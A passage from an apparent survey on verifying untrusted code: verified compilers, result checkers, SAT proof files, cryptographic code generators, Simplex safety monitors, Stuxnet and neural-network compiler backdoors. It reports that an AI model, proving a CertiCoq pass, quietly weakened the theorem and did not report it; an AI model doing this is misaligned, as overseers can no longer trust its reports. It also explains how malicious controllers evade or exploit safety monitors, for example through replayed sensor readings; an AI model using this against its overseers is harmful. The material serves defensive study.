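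The compiler in this attack isn't malicious, and it follows every rule of the sandbox described for Thompson's compiler. Sandboxing sudo can't help either, because sudo, like login, must be able to grant access. Diverse double-compiling would find nothing wrong with Clang, because the bug is in Clang's source code.

A proof of semantic preservation rules out the attack, provided that sudo's source has no undefined behavior and the proof covers the part of the compiler where the mistranslation would have occurred. The changed source code never gives an unapproved user administrator rights, and compiled code can do only what its source allows, so the compiled sudo doesn't either. This is true whether or not anybody knows about the bug. The six bugs that Csmith found in CompCert's front end were outside the proof, and an attacker might have been able to use one of them.

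In the blog post *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors*, Regehr adds that translation validation would detect the mistranslation when it happened. For users who have neither a verified compiler nor translation validation, he suggests recompiling the system with a different compiler or a different version of the same one. That would have defeated this backdoor, which worked only with the compiler it was made for.

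The researchers did not claim that this attack is easy. They hoped a reviewer would reject their change because it was needlessly complicated. Anyone who tested the program with the right compiler could also have noticed that it let everybody in. But they thought a patient attacker who sent such changes to many projects would sometimes succeed. The attacker could also deny wrongdoing, because his code was correct.

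### Proofs written with an AI system's help

Writing the proofs is most of the work of building a verified compiler, so AI systems that write them could make such compilers much more common. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) tested this approach on CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. Experts had taken several months to prove one of its passes correct. She asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to prove the correctness of a related pass, which gives every intermediate result of a calculation its own name. Somebody had previously tried to write this proof by hand but put it aside because it was too complicated.

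The model first tried to complete the abandoned proof and got stuck. It then started again, using the experts' finished proof as a template, and completed the new proof in about 96 hours. It often worked for hours without supervision, though Paraskevopoulou suggested which part to do next and explained some of the reasoning in plain English. She wrote almost none of the proof herself, but corrected two commands near the end of one file. The result has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the human proof, partly because the model's style is wordier.

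The 96 hours are not directly comparable with the experts' months, because the experts also had to invent the method and Paraskevopoulou didn't record how much of her own time the work took. The experiment is good evidence that a model can adapt a known proof to a similar pass, but much weaker evidence that a model could have produced the first proof. Adapting known proofs is a large part of the work in a compiler with many passes.

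A proof checker in principle removes the need to trust a proof's author, whether an expert, a language model or an attacker, but it still matters what the proof proves. In the proof for CertiCoq's new pass, the model had to show that a program that runs forever still does so after compilation. The usual method limits the number of steps in each run and shows that if the source program uses up its limit, the compiled program uses up a limit at least as large. This fails for the new pass, because a source program that takes three steps can become a compiled program that takes two. The model removed the requirement from the theorem, put a zero where the number of steps belonged, and did not report the change. Rocq accepted the proof because the weaker theorem was true.

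Paraskevopoulou discovered this only when a later proof needed the missing part. She calls it the most concerning behavior she saw, and recommends careful human review of the statements as well as the proofs. The theorem takes far less time to read than 7,783 lines of proof, but a reader also has to check the definitions it uses. In the whole-program version, for example, any two functions count as equivalent results. If a program returns a function, that theorem guarantees only that the compiled program also returns a function, not that it returns the right one.

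CertiCoq's finished proof covers only programs that terminate. This matters less than it would for a C compiler, because Rocq requires every function to terminate. The same theorem for a C compiler would not cover a web server, which is meant to run until someone stops it.

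## Solvers and cryptographic code generators whose answers are checked

The validator for seL4 checked GCC's output without needing any theorem about GCC. The same approach works for many programs that aren't compilers. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) proposed checking a program's output as an alternative to testing, which can miss errors, and to proving the program correct, which is often too hard.

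### Checkers and certificates

A program checker in Blum and Kannan's sense receives an input x and a program P that is supposed to compute a function f, and it may run P on x and on other inputs of its choice. It should almost certainly accept if P is right on every input, and almost certainly reject if P(x) is wrong. The checker must also be simpler than any known program for f, since otherwise it could just compute f itself, perhaps with the same mistakes.

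This definition assumes that P always gives the same answer to the same question. A malicious program with a memory could detect the extra questions and adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones. A sandbox that erases the program's memory between calls prevents this.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys algorithms that shift work from the checker to the program. The program returns an answer together with a certificate, extra data that lets a small, trusted program check the answer. Suppose a host wants to know whether guests can be seated at two tables so that nobody shares a table with an enemy. If the program answers yes, the certificate is a seating plan. If it answers no, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Neighbors in the ring have to sit at different tables, so the tables must alternate around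 the ring, but with an odd number of guests this puts the last guest at the same table as the first, who is an enemy. The host has to understand why such a ring rules out a plan, but doesn't need to know that such a ring exists whenever there is no plan.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. Mehlhorn's talk *Certifying Algorithms* points out that a developer could keep the program secret and publish only the checker. The checker is often small enough to prove correct. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes such proofs for checkers from LEDA, a library of algorithms.

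These researchers were worried about bugs, but the guarantee also covers malice. Let R(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable answer to x. A sound checker K satisfies

for every x, y and w, if K(x, y, w) accepts, then R(x, y).

This statement doesn't depend on which program produced y and w, so it holds even if an attacker wrote both. The attacker can still exploit a bug in the checker by sending a malformed certificate, so the checker has to handle any input safely.

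### Checking a matrix product

Some answers need no certificate. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, or matrices, takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to check a claimed product C = AB:

1. Toss a coin for each of the n entries of a column r, and write 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
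3. Multiply C by r, and accept if Cr is equal to A(Br).

This takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the test rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both A(Br) and Cr are (19, 43), so C passes. C also passes for (0, 0) but fails for (1, 1), so the test catches this error exactly half the time.

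A wrong product passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, and entry i of Dr is d·rⱼ + s, where s comes from the other entries in row i of D. Suppose we toss the coin for rⱼ last, so s is already fixed. Then entry i is s if rⱼ = 0 and s + d if rⱼ = 1. These values differ, so at most one of them is zero, and C passes with probability at most 1/2. It passes twenty independent rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

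A rare trigger doesn't help a malicious program here, because Freivalds' test runs on the actual input and chooses its random vector r after the program has committed to C. The bound therefore applies to every A, B and C, including those an attacker picks. The bound fails if the attacker can predict r. For example, an attacker who knew that r would always end in 0 could put anything in the last column of C. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, the test has to allow small differences, and the attacker can hide an error that small.

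### Correcting a program that is sometimes wrong

For some functions, a user can get right answers from a program that is occasionally wrong. Linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), are one example. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld worked out the method, and *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains it.

Let f(x) be the last three digits of 7x, for x from 0 to 999, with all sums and differences also reduced to three digits. Suppose a program P computes f correctly on at least 99 percent of inputs, but its author has made it return a wrong answer for 77. A user who needs f(77) picks a random number r, say 400, and asks P about 477 and 400 instead. P returns 339 and 800. Subtracting gives −461, and adding 1,000 gives 539, which equals 7 × 77.

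Taken separately, x + r and r are both completely random numbers, so P is wrong on each with probability at most 1 percent. One attempt therefore fails at most 2 percent of the time. If the user makes nine attempts with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is below one in two million. This holds for every x, even 77, for which the attacker prepared a wrong answer, because P receives 77 only by chance.

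The user must also check that P is right on most inputs. One test compares P(x + y) with P(x) + P(y) for random x and y. A program that computes 8x also passes this test, so a second test checks that P(x + 1) equals P(x) + 7. As with Blum and Kannan's checkers, P's answers must not depend on earlier inputs. The method also requires a function whose value at one point can be computed from its values at random other points, though researchers have tried related ideas on machine-learning models with backdoors.

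### SAT solvers and proofs that no solution exists

A SAT solver takes a formula with true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. The formula is a list of clauses, each with several alternatives, at least one of which has to hold. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs. The formula might describe a sequence of steps that takes the chip into a forbidden state, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" means the design is safe.

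If the solver answers "satisfiable", it also gives values that anyone can check by substituting them into the formula. A solver built to hide a flaw in a chip would answer "unsatisfiable", without giving any values to check. The engineer can't confirm that answer by trying every combination of values, because even 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

Solvers therefore write a proof file as they work. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) uses a format called DRAT, which lists clauses to add to the formula or delete from it. Deleting a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, because it only removes a condition. The checker verifies that adding each new clause can't do so either. The last added clause is empty, so it offers no alternatives and nothing can satisfy it. The final formula therefore has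 no solution, and since no step could have turned a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one, the original has none either.

Take the four clauses

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b), (not a or not b).

The proof file first adds the clause "a". To check this step, the checker sets a to false. The first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false, a contradiction. The file next adds the empty clause. The clause "a" now forces a to be true, so the third clause forces b to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. This contradiction completes the proof. The checker only follows values that a clause forces, a procedure called unit propagation.

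DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula. Suppose a new clause N contains the alternative x. For every existing clause that contains "not x", the checker confirms by unit propagation that either N or the rest of that clause must be true. If a solution violates N, the rest of each such clause is therefore true, so changing x from false to true satisfies N without violating any of them. A formula that had a solution therefore still has one after N is added. Solvers need such steps for shortcuts like "assume without loss of generality".

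Heule and colleagues used DRAT to settle a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. Can we divide the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5? In their formula, the variable xᵢ is true if the number i is in the first group. Each triple gives two clauses, which for 3, 4 and 5 are

(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅).

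They found that such a division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A computer can check a division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Showing that none exists for 7,825 took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 processor cores, and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. Compression reduced it only to 14 terabytes, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file that describes how they split the problem into cases. Anyone can regenerate the proof from this file in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. The checker is much simpler than the solver, even when it isn't much quicker.

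The researchers estimated that the problem would take 300,000 hours with the case-splitting program's standard settings. They reduced this to 35,000 by adjusting several constants by hand. They didn't have to prove anything about the constants, because bad ones could only waste time. A malicious case-splitting program, however, could have left out the only case that contained a solution, so the full proof includes a section showing that the million cases cover every possibility.

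The proof is about the formula, so somebody has to check that the formula expresses the original question. If the program that wrote the formula had wrongly included 3, 4 and 6 as a triple, "unsatisfiable" could have been a correct answer to a different question. That program has only 19 lines, so a person can check it by reading it.

When a formula is satisfiable, the solver's author can choose among the solutions, just as the sorting routine's author could choose between tied bids. One solution that Heule and colleagues found for 7,824 assigns only 4,925 of the 6,492 numbers that occur in triples to a group, and the other 1,567 can go in either. The choice doesn't matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether a division exists, but it might matter a great deal to a hospital that plans shifts with a SAT solver, because the solver's author could decide who works at Christmas.

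### Arithmetic for encrypted connections

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it usually agrees on a key with the website by doing arithmetic modulo a large prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after division by the prime. One widely used prime is 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Numbers of this size don't fit into a 64-bit processor register, so programs split them into pieces called limbs. With five limbs, the number they represent is

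eval(x) = x₀ + 2⁵¹x₁ + 2¹⁰²x₂ + 2¹⁵³x₃ + 2²⁰⁴x₄.

Experts traditionally wrote this code by hand for each prime and type of processor, and sometimes made mistakes. In their 2019 paper *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues set out to replace this handwritten code. In a talk about the paper, they quote an email exchange about OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library. According to comments in its code, certain sums couldn't overflow, but they could, and the first proposed correction was also wrong. In some protocols, an attacker who knows which inputs cause such an error can work out a secret key, even if the error is rare.

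The code is complicated, but its specification is short. For multiplication modulo a prime p, it is

eval(mul(x, y)) ≡ eval(x) · eval(y) (mod p),

together with limits on the size of the limbs. Every user of the function wants exactly this, whichever processor it runs on.

Erbsen and colleagues proved their code generator, Fiat Cryptography, correct. They wrote general multiplication algorithms for lists of limbs of any length and proved them correct in Coq. The generator then fills in a particular prime and number of limbs, simplifies the result until no lists remain, and works out how many bits each intermediate value needs. They proved these steps correct too, so a new prime requires no new proof. An earlier verification project had needed 27 times as many annotations for 2²⁵⁵ − 19 as for 2¹²⁷ − 1 with the same algorithm.

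The output is C code, so the user has to trust a C compiler to translate it correctly. When the researchers first ran their code for P-256, another common standard, it gave wrong results because GCC 7.1.1 had mistranslated it.

Google adopted the generated code in BoringSSL, its cryptographic library, which Chrome and Android use. For one set of operations, the new code was more than twice as fast as the code it replaced, partly because of hand-written lookup tables. In a later talk, *Fiat Cryptography*, the developers estimate that their code probably runs in over 95 percent of browsers' encrypted web connections.

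### Machine code from a random search

*CryptOpt*, a 2023 paper by Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, describes a tool of the same name that replaces the C compiler with a random search for fast machine code. The tool starts with an arbitrary translation of Fiat Cryptography's intermediate code. It then swaps one instruction for an equivalent or moves an instruction, runs the old and new versions on the actual processor, and keeps the new one if it isn't slower. It tries 1,000 changes from each of 20 starting points, then another 180,000 on the best result.

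Nobody has proved anything about this search. When it finishes, a separate checker compares the result with the intermediate code. The checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers and labels each expression, using rules of algebra to give equal expressions, such as x + y and y + x, the same label. If the two programs' outputs have the same labels, the programs are equivalent for all inputs. A backdoor that changed the product of one particular pair of numbers would change the expression for the output, and the checker would reject the code. Like the validator for seL4, the checker may also reject correct code.

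A Coq proof shows that the checker accepts only equivalent programs. The theorem also requires the machine code to change only the memory in its outputs and its own working area, so the specification includes containment. Like CompCert's theorem, it doesn't cover leftover memory contents, so a malicious search could produce code that leaves part of a secret in the working area.

Compared with GCC 12.1 and Clang 15.0.6, the code was on average 1.74 and 1.40 times as fast across nine primes and ten processors. The results for multiplication vary considerably:

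| Arithmetic for | Speed relative to GCC | Speed relative to Clang | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve25519 (2²⁵⁵ − 19) | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| P-256 | 2.61 | 1.70 | 1.07 |
| secp256k1 (Bitcoin) | 2.62 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| P-521 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 3.14 |
| SIKEp434 | 2.43 | 1.70 | 315.23 |

CryptOpt did worst on some of the longest functions, probably because a single small change has too little effect on their running time to measure. Its code ran about as fast as machine code that experts had tuned by hand. In complete Curve25519 calculations, its code was slightly faster than one of OpenSSL's versions and slightly slower than another.

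BoringSSL includes code from CryptOpt, according to *Fiat Cryptography*, a note that accompanies the library's source code. BoringSSL's developers edited the generated files by hand so that debugging tools could trace function calls through them, then reran the checker on the edited versions. A proof about the generator would not have covered the edited files. The theorem doesn't cover the tracing feature, which the developers check with ordinary tests.

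Kuepper and colleagues also ran the search on C code from Bitcoin's library. The result was 4 percent faster than the library's hand-tuned machine code. The search and the checker were the same as before, but the researchers couldn't check the result because Fiat Cryptography had no matching version to use as the specification.

### Where answers can't be checked

Some problems have a precise specification but no known quick way to check the answer. If a program plans a delivery route, anyone can add up the distances, but no known type of certificate is always short and proves that no shorter route exists. The same is probably true of unsatisfiable formulas in general, and some may need proofs far larger than 200 terabytes. McConnell and colleagues show that any deterministic program can supply certificates of a kind if somebody has already proved it correct, but a checker was supposed to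 make that proof unnecessary.

In other cases, the output doesn't contain the information a checker would need. A key generator should choose a secret key that nobody can predict, but a malicious one can return keys from a list its author has kept. Every key on the list is valid, and an honest generator could have returned it by chance, so examining the key won't reveal the fraud. The user can avoid this by generating the random bits separately and giving them to the program as input. The input then determines the correct key, and a second program can recompute it.

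People may also disagree about which answers are acceptable. If a company uses an untrusted program to summarize contracts, a checker can confirm that the summary names the right parties and is under a page long. Two lawyers could still disagree about what it should include, and the program's author can make the summary omit the clause that lets the other side cancel.

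## Controllers behind a safety monitor

A controller is a program that runs a machine. Many times a second, it reads the machine's sensors and sends a command, such as how hard to brake or how far to open a valve. A sandbox can keep a controller away from files and networks, but it has to let the commands through, and those alone can crash a car. The user can't put the output in a second sandbox, as they could with a compiled game, because the commands go straight to the engine and brakes.

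It is often impossible, too, to check each command for correctness the way the purchasing office checked its sorted lists. Two good drivers rarely press the pedals exactly alike, and nobody can say which of them is right. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) suggests an easier test. A command is safe to carry out as long as a simpler, trusted controller could still take over afterwards, even if nobody can tell whether the command is correct.

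### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, built this test into a design called Simplex, which has three parts:

- The complex controller normally runs the machine. It may perform very well, but nobody has verified it.
- The safety controller is simple enough to verify, and its main job is to keep the machine safe.
- The decision module monitors the machine and switches to the safety controller when necessary.

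*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a system with a controller behind a safety monitor to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarizes Sha's 2001 paper of the same title, which explained the idea. Sha separates critical requirements from desirable ones. In sorting, a correct list is critical, and the purchasing office's wrapper guaranteed one. For a machine, staying within safe limits is critical, and almost everything else, including finishing the job, is desirable. Simplex therefore guarantees much less than the wrapper did.

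The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its backup uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions that the backup can handle. Sha's group also ran a public demonstration in which people uploaded their own software over the web to keep a pendulum upright. They could include bugs on purpose, and the system would take back control before the pendulum fell.

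### Recoverable states

The decision module has to switch early enough for the safety controller to succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operational limits. The module can't wait until a state is inadmissible, because a violation may become unavoidable before then. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, when no controller can prevent the crash.

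The decision module therefore uses a smaller set of states, R, called the recoverable states. These are admissible states from which the safety controller can keep the machine inside R forever. The module allows a command only if the machine will stay in R until the next check, and otherwise it switches to the safety controller. As with the certificate checkers, the guarantee holds even if the untrusted code is buggy or malicious: a machine that starts in R never leaves it, whatever the complex controller does.

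R depends on both the machine and the safety controller. A car whose safety controller can steer around obstacles has more recoverable states than one whose safety controller can only brake, so its complex controller has more freedom.

For many machines, engineers can calculate a suitable R. They treat each state as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity, such as speed or temperature. The limits on these quantities enclose a region with flat sides. Standard optimization software finds the largest ellipsoid inside this region that the state never leaves while the safety controller is running. Chemical plants often have no precise model, so their engineers may have to find R by experiment.

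Calculating R is still the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes formulas that look only one control period ahead. They take little computing power, but they can be overcautious and are only as reliable as the mathematical description of R they use.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², its monitor acts every 0.1 seconds, and its safety controller simply brakes as hard as possible. A car with speed v and braking power b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. It is therefore in a recoverable state if the gap g to the obstacle satisfies

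g ≥ v²/2b,

which is 40 m at this speed.

The untrusted controller now asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s². If the monitor allows this, it can't intervene for the next 0.1 seconds. In that time the car travels 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s, and from that speed it needs another 40.8 m to stop. The command is safe only if the gap is at least about 42.8 m. For any acceleration a and any interval T between checks, the condition is

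g ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b.

If the gap is only 42.5 m, the monitor rejects the command. Under Simplex, the safety controller then takes over and brakes. Some newer designs, called safety filters, instead change the command as little as possible. Here a filter would reduce the acceleration from 2 m/s² to about 1.2 m/s².

After any command that passes the check, the remaining gap is at least the car's new stopping distance, so the car can still stop in time. If a command fails the check, full braking reduces the stopping distance as fast as it reduces the gap. The car therefore never hits the obstacle, even if the controller is designed to crash it.

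This argument relies on the figures being right. Suppose the gap is 43 m, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The monitor allows the acceleration and brakes at the next check, but the car still hits the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s. If the brakes are fine but the sensor reads 43 m when the gap is 38 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

### Monitors derived from a proof

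Most machines are harder to describe than this car, and it is easy to get the monitor's formula slightly wrong. ModelPlex, a feature of the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives the formula from a proof. An engineer writes a model that describes the machine's motion and lists what a controller may do in each situation. Once the engineer has proved that every permitted choice is safe, ModelPlex turns the list into a formula that compares the values before and after each decision. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) notes that such a formula can check a controller whose inner workings are unknown.

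ModelPlex's formulas use exact real numbers, which computers can only approximate. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that turns the formulas into machine code without losing the guarantee. The tool calculates an upper and a lower bound for each number, and if the bounds leave a comparison undecided, it treats the check as failed. The CakeML compiler then produces the final program.

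Their main example is a robot that drives along a corridor. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, V the robot's maximum speed, ε the longest time between decisions, and v⁺ the speed the controller has chosen. The monitor's main condition is

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

The robot is allowed to drive if it can't reach the obstacle before the next decision, and it is always allowed to stop. Another condition prevents the controller from changing the recorded distance.

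A second formula compares successive sensor readings and reports a violation if they don't fit the model, for example because the robot seems to have moved faster than V. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that the monitor can discard a bad decision before it reaches the motors, but can't undo a model violation, which has already happened in the physical world. Bohrer and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe as long as the program reports no violation of the model. After a violation, the monitor can still stop the robot, but the proof no longer guarantees that stopping is enough to keep it safe.

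The monitor was tested on a small robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s, starting 75 cm from an obstacle. A controller that behaved correctly didn't trigger the monitor. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up near the obstacle, the monitor took over about 4.6 cm away, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm short of it.

In the model, the robot stops instantly. This simplification is reasonable for a robot that needs 2.5 cm to stop, especially since the researchers allowed for that distance in the sensor readings, but it would be useless for the car. The tool also produced monitors for a train and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration, but the hardware tests used only the slow robot.

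The trusted computing base includes the cores of two theorem provers, a hand-written parser and the software that solves the arithmetic. The proof also assumes that the untrusted controller can't write to the monitor's memory. Sandboxing still has a role because a controller that could overwrite the monitor could send any command. Sha adds that the trusted parts must run on time. Otherwise, a malicious controller could delay the brakes by using up all the processor's time.

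### Learned controllers and aircraft

Researchers often call the monitor a shield when the controller learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The shield blocks unsafe actions during training because some trials would wreck a real machine. It can stay in place afterwards, and engineers don't have to verify it again whenever they retrain the controller. Even a controller with a backdoor can't make the shield allow an unsafe command, though it can choose the worst of the safe ones.

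Simplex normally requires a verified safety controller, which rules out many powerful control methods. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking commands at run time. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the researchers proved that the aircraft would not collide.

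Aircraft engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, and it has saved a pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

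*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the aircraft approaches a limit. It passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. Those tests are better evidence than ordinary flights would be that the filter can restrain a malicious controller, but someone writing such a controller could look for weaknesses that no test pilot would think of.

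Proofs are also difficult for test flights, because one purpose of a test flight is to find out how the aircraft behaves. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) therefore uses simulated flights to calibrate warnings that give the pilot time to abort a maneuver. The resulting guarantee is statistical, which may be enough for an honest pilot, but a malicious controller could steer towards the rare conditions in which the warning fails.

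The monitor's code can have bugs too. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on NASA drones and warned of dangerous changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The developers proved that the monitors' C code was correct, but relied on random tests and measurements to show that it would not crash or use too much time or memory.

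ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an active industry standard, offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function when it is designed. Rules for AI are less settled. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the European Union's aviation regulator is moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

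### Harm within the safe set

The car's monitor enforces a narrow security property, that the car never hits a fixed obstacle. A malicious controller can satisfy this property and still keep the car in the garage or drive the passengers to the wrong city. Bohrer and colleagues deliberately leave smooth driving and saving power to the untrusted controller, because neither affects safety in their model.

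A controller can also do harm by using the monitor. It could drive towards a parked truck until the monitor brakes hard, causing a rear-end collision with the car behind. The monitor would have worked as designed, because the formula covers only the obstacle in front. The controller could also accelerate and brake repeatedly until the brakes are too worn to achieve 5 m/s², at which point the original guarantee no longer holds.

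Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance is meant to increase confidence in a system's safety, but that users still need some confidence in the controller itself. A monitor therefore does not fully solve the problem of an untrusted author.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, attacked both the machines and the system that protected them. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how the attack was meant to work.

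The plant used thousands of centrifuges with fragile, fast-spinning rotors. They broke so often that Iran had built a protection system to keep the plant running. The system closed valves around a failing centrifuge and opened an exhaust valve if the gas pressure rose too high. An early version of Stuxnet took over the industrial controllers that ran this system, and its attack had three main steps:

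1. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that the operators and the alarm software would see nothing wrong.
2. It closed valves to trap the gas inside, which made the pressure rise.
3. It kept the exhaust valves shut, probably by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure seemed normal.

The plant's legitimate control code continued to run during the attack, but it received the false readings, and its commands had no effect.

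A formally verified monitor in the same position would also have failed. If someone replays readings from an open road to the car's monitor, the monitor will let the car accelerate into the wall. Checking the readings against a physical model doesn't necessarily help, because the replayed readings came from the real system. The monitor might detect that the readings don't respond to its commands, but it wouldn't need to send any while the readings look normal.

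*S3A* (2012) moves the safety controller and decision module to a separate chip so that malware in the main controller can't alter them. This helps only if the chip gets its readings directly from sensors that the attacker can't change. An attacker can also target the separate hardware. At Natanz, different controllers ran the protection system and set the rotor speed, and Stuxnet's creators wrote code to attack both.

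The later version raised the rotor speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and sped them up again. An independent speed limit could have blocked the first attack but not the second, because centrifuges pass through all those speeds whenever they stop and start. The second attack did harm by repeating this cycle unnecessarily, since centrifuges vibrate at certain speeds along the way and can break.

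Langner thinks the attackers deliberately avoided a sudden catastrophe because it would have revealed the attack. The early version of Stuxnet was meant to make the rotors wear out sooner, and it monitored the centrifuges closely so that it could stop before the damage became obvious. A safety monitor that prevents only disasters would have done little to stop this plan. It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did, because outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected and the plant's problems in 2009 could have had other causes.

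### When the safe set becomes a full specification

Users can respond to each of these attacks by adding a rule, such as one that forbids the car to brake hard when another car is close behind, or one that lets the rotors stop only twice a month. Each rule prevents some harmful behavior but requires reliable measurements and a model of more of the world. A rule about other cars, for example, needs assumptions about how people drive. With enough rules, the list becomes a definition of good driving, and nobody has written a complete one.

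Goals are harder to enforce than limits. Suppose the owner requires the car to reach the hospital by six o'clock. To guarantee this, the monitor can count a state as recoverable only if the safety controller could still get the car there on time. A safety controller that only brakes is therefore no longer enough. It must be able to drive the whole route by itself, though it may be slower or less comfortable than the untrusted controller. In general, Simplex can't guarantee any result that its safety controller couldn't achieve alone.

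Sometimes the limits and the goal are almost the same. Sha's example of a component that nobody can verify is a hospital patient who presses a button for more painkiller. A maximum dose keeps the pump safe however often the patient presses the button. If an untrusted program chose the dose instead, the maximum would still prevent an overdose, but the program could leave the patient in pain all night. A minimum dose would help, though the right minimum depends on the patient's weight, condition and other medicines. If the doctors narrow the range until they would accept every dose in it, they have written the prescription themselves and hardly need the program.

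## Compilers for neural networks

A compiled neural network should give the same answers as the original. The owner of a self-driving car has no specification this short.

A neural network multiplies the numbers that represent its input, such as a picture, by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers until it has a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. Developers usually write networks in a framework such as PyTorch. A neural-network compiler turns the network into faster code for a particular processor, and some phones and other small devices can't run the network without this step.

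### Why compiled networks give different numbers

These compilers save time by fusing several operations into one, so that the processor reads and writes memory less often, and by dividing long sums among parts of the processor that work in parallel. Both change the order of the arithmetic, and because computers round after every step, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c).

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example. A network with two operations computes

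((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.

A compiler called TVM combines the constants in advance, so the compiled network computes

0.1x + 0.2.

The two formulas are equal for every x. But in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the original returns 0.30000000000000004 for x = 1. If the compiler calculates 0.3 − 0.1 in the same arithmetic, it gets 0.19999999999999998 instead of 0.2, and the compiled network returns 0.3.

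The result also depends on the processor. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added up the squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01, on two Nvidia processors. The correct total is 1, but the A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the H100 about 0.99999905. The results differ because the processors group the additions differently.

### Three kinds of equivalence

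Let M(x) be the original network's scores for an input x, and C(x) the compiled network's scores. Chen and colleagues define three ways in which the two can agree:

- **Semantic equivalence:** M(x) = C(x) for every x. All scores are identical to the last digit.
- **Decision equivalence:** M(x) and C(x) have their highest score at the same label for every x.
- **Observable decision equivalence:** M(x) and C(x) have their highest score at the same label for every x in a finite sample, usually a random one.

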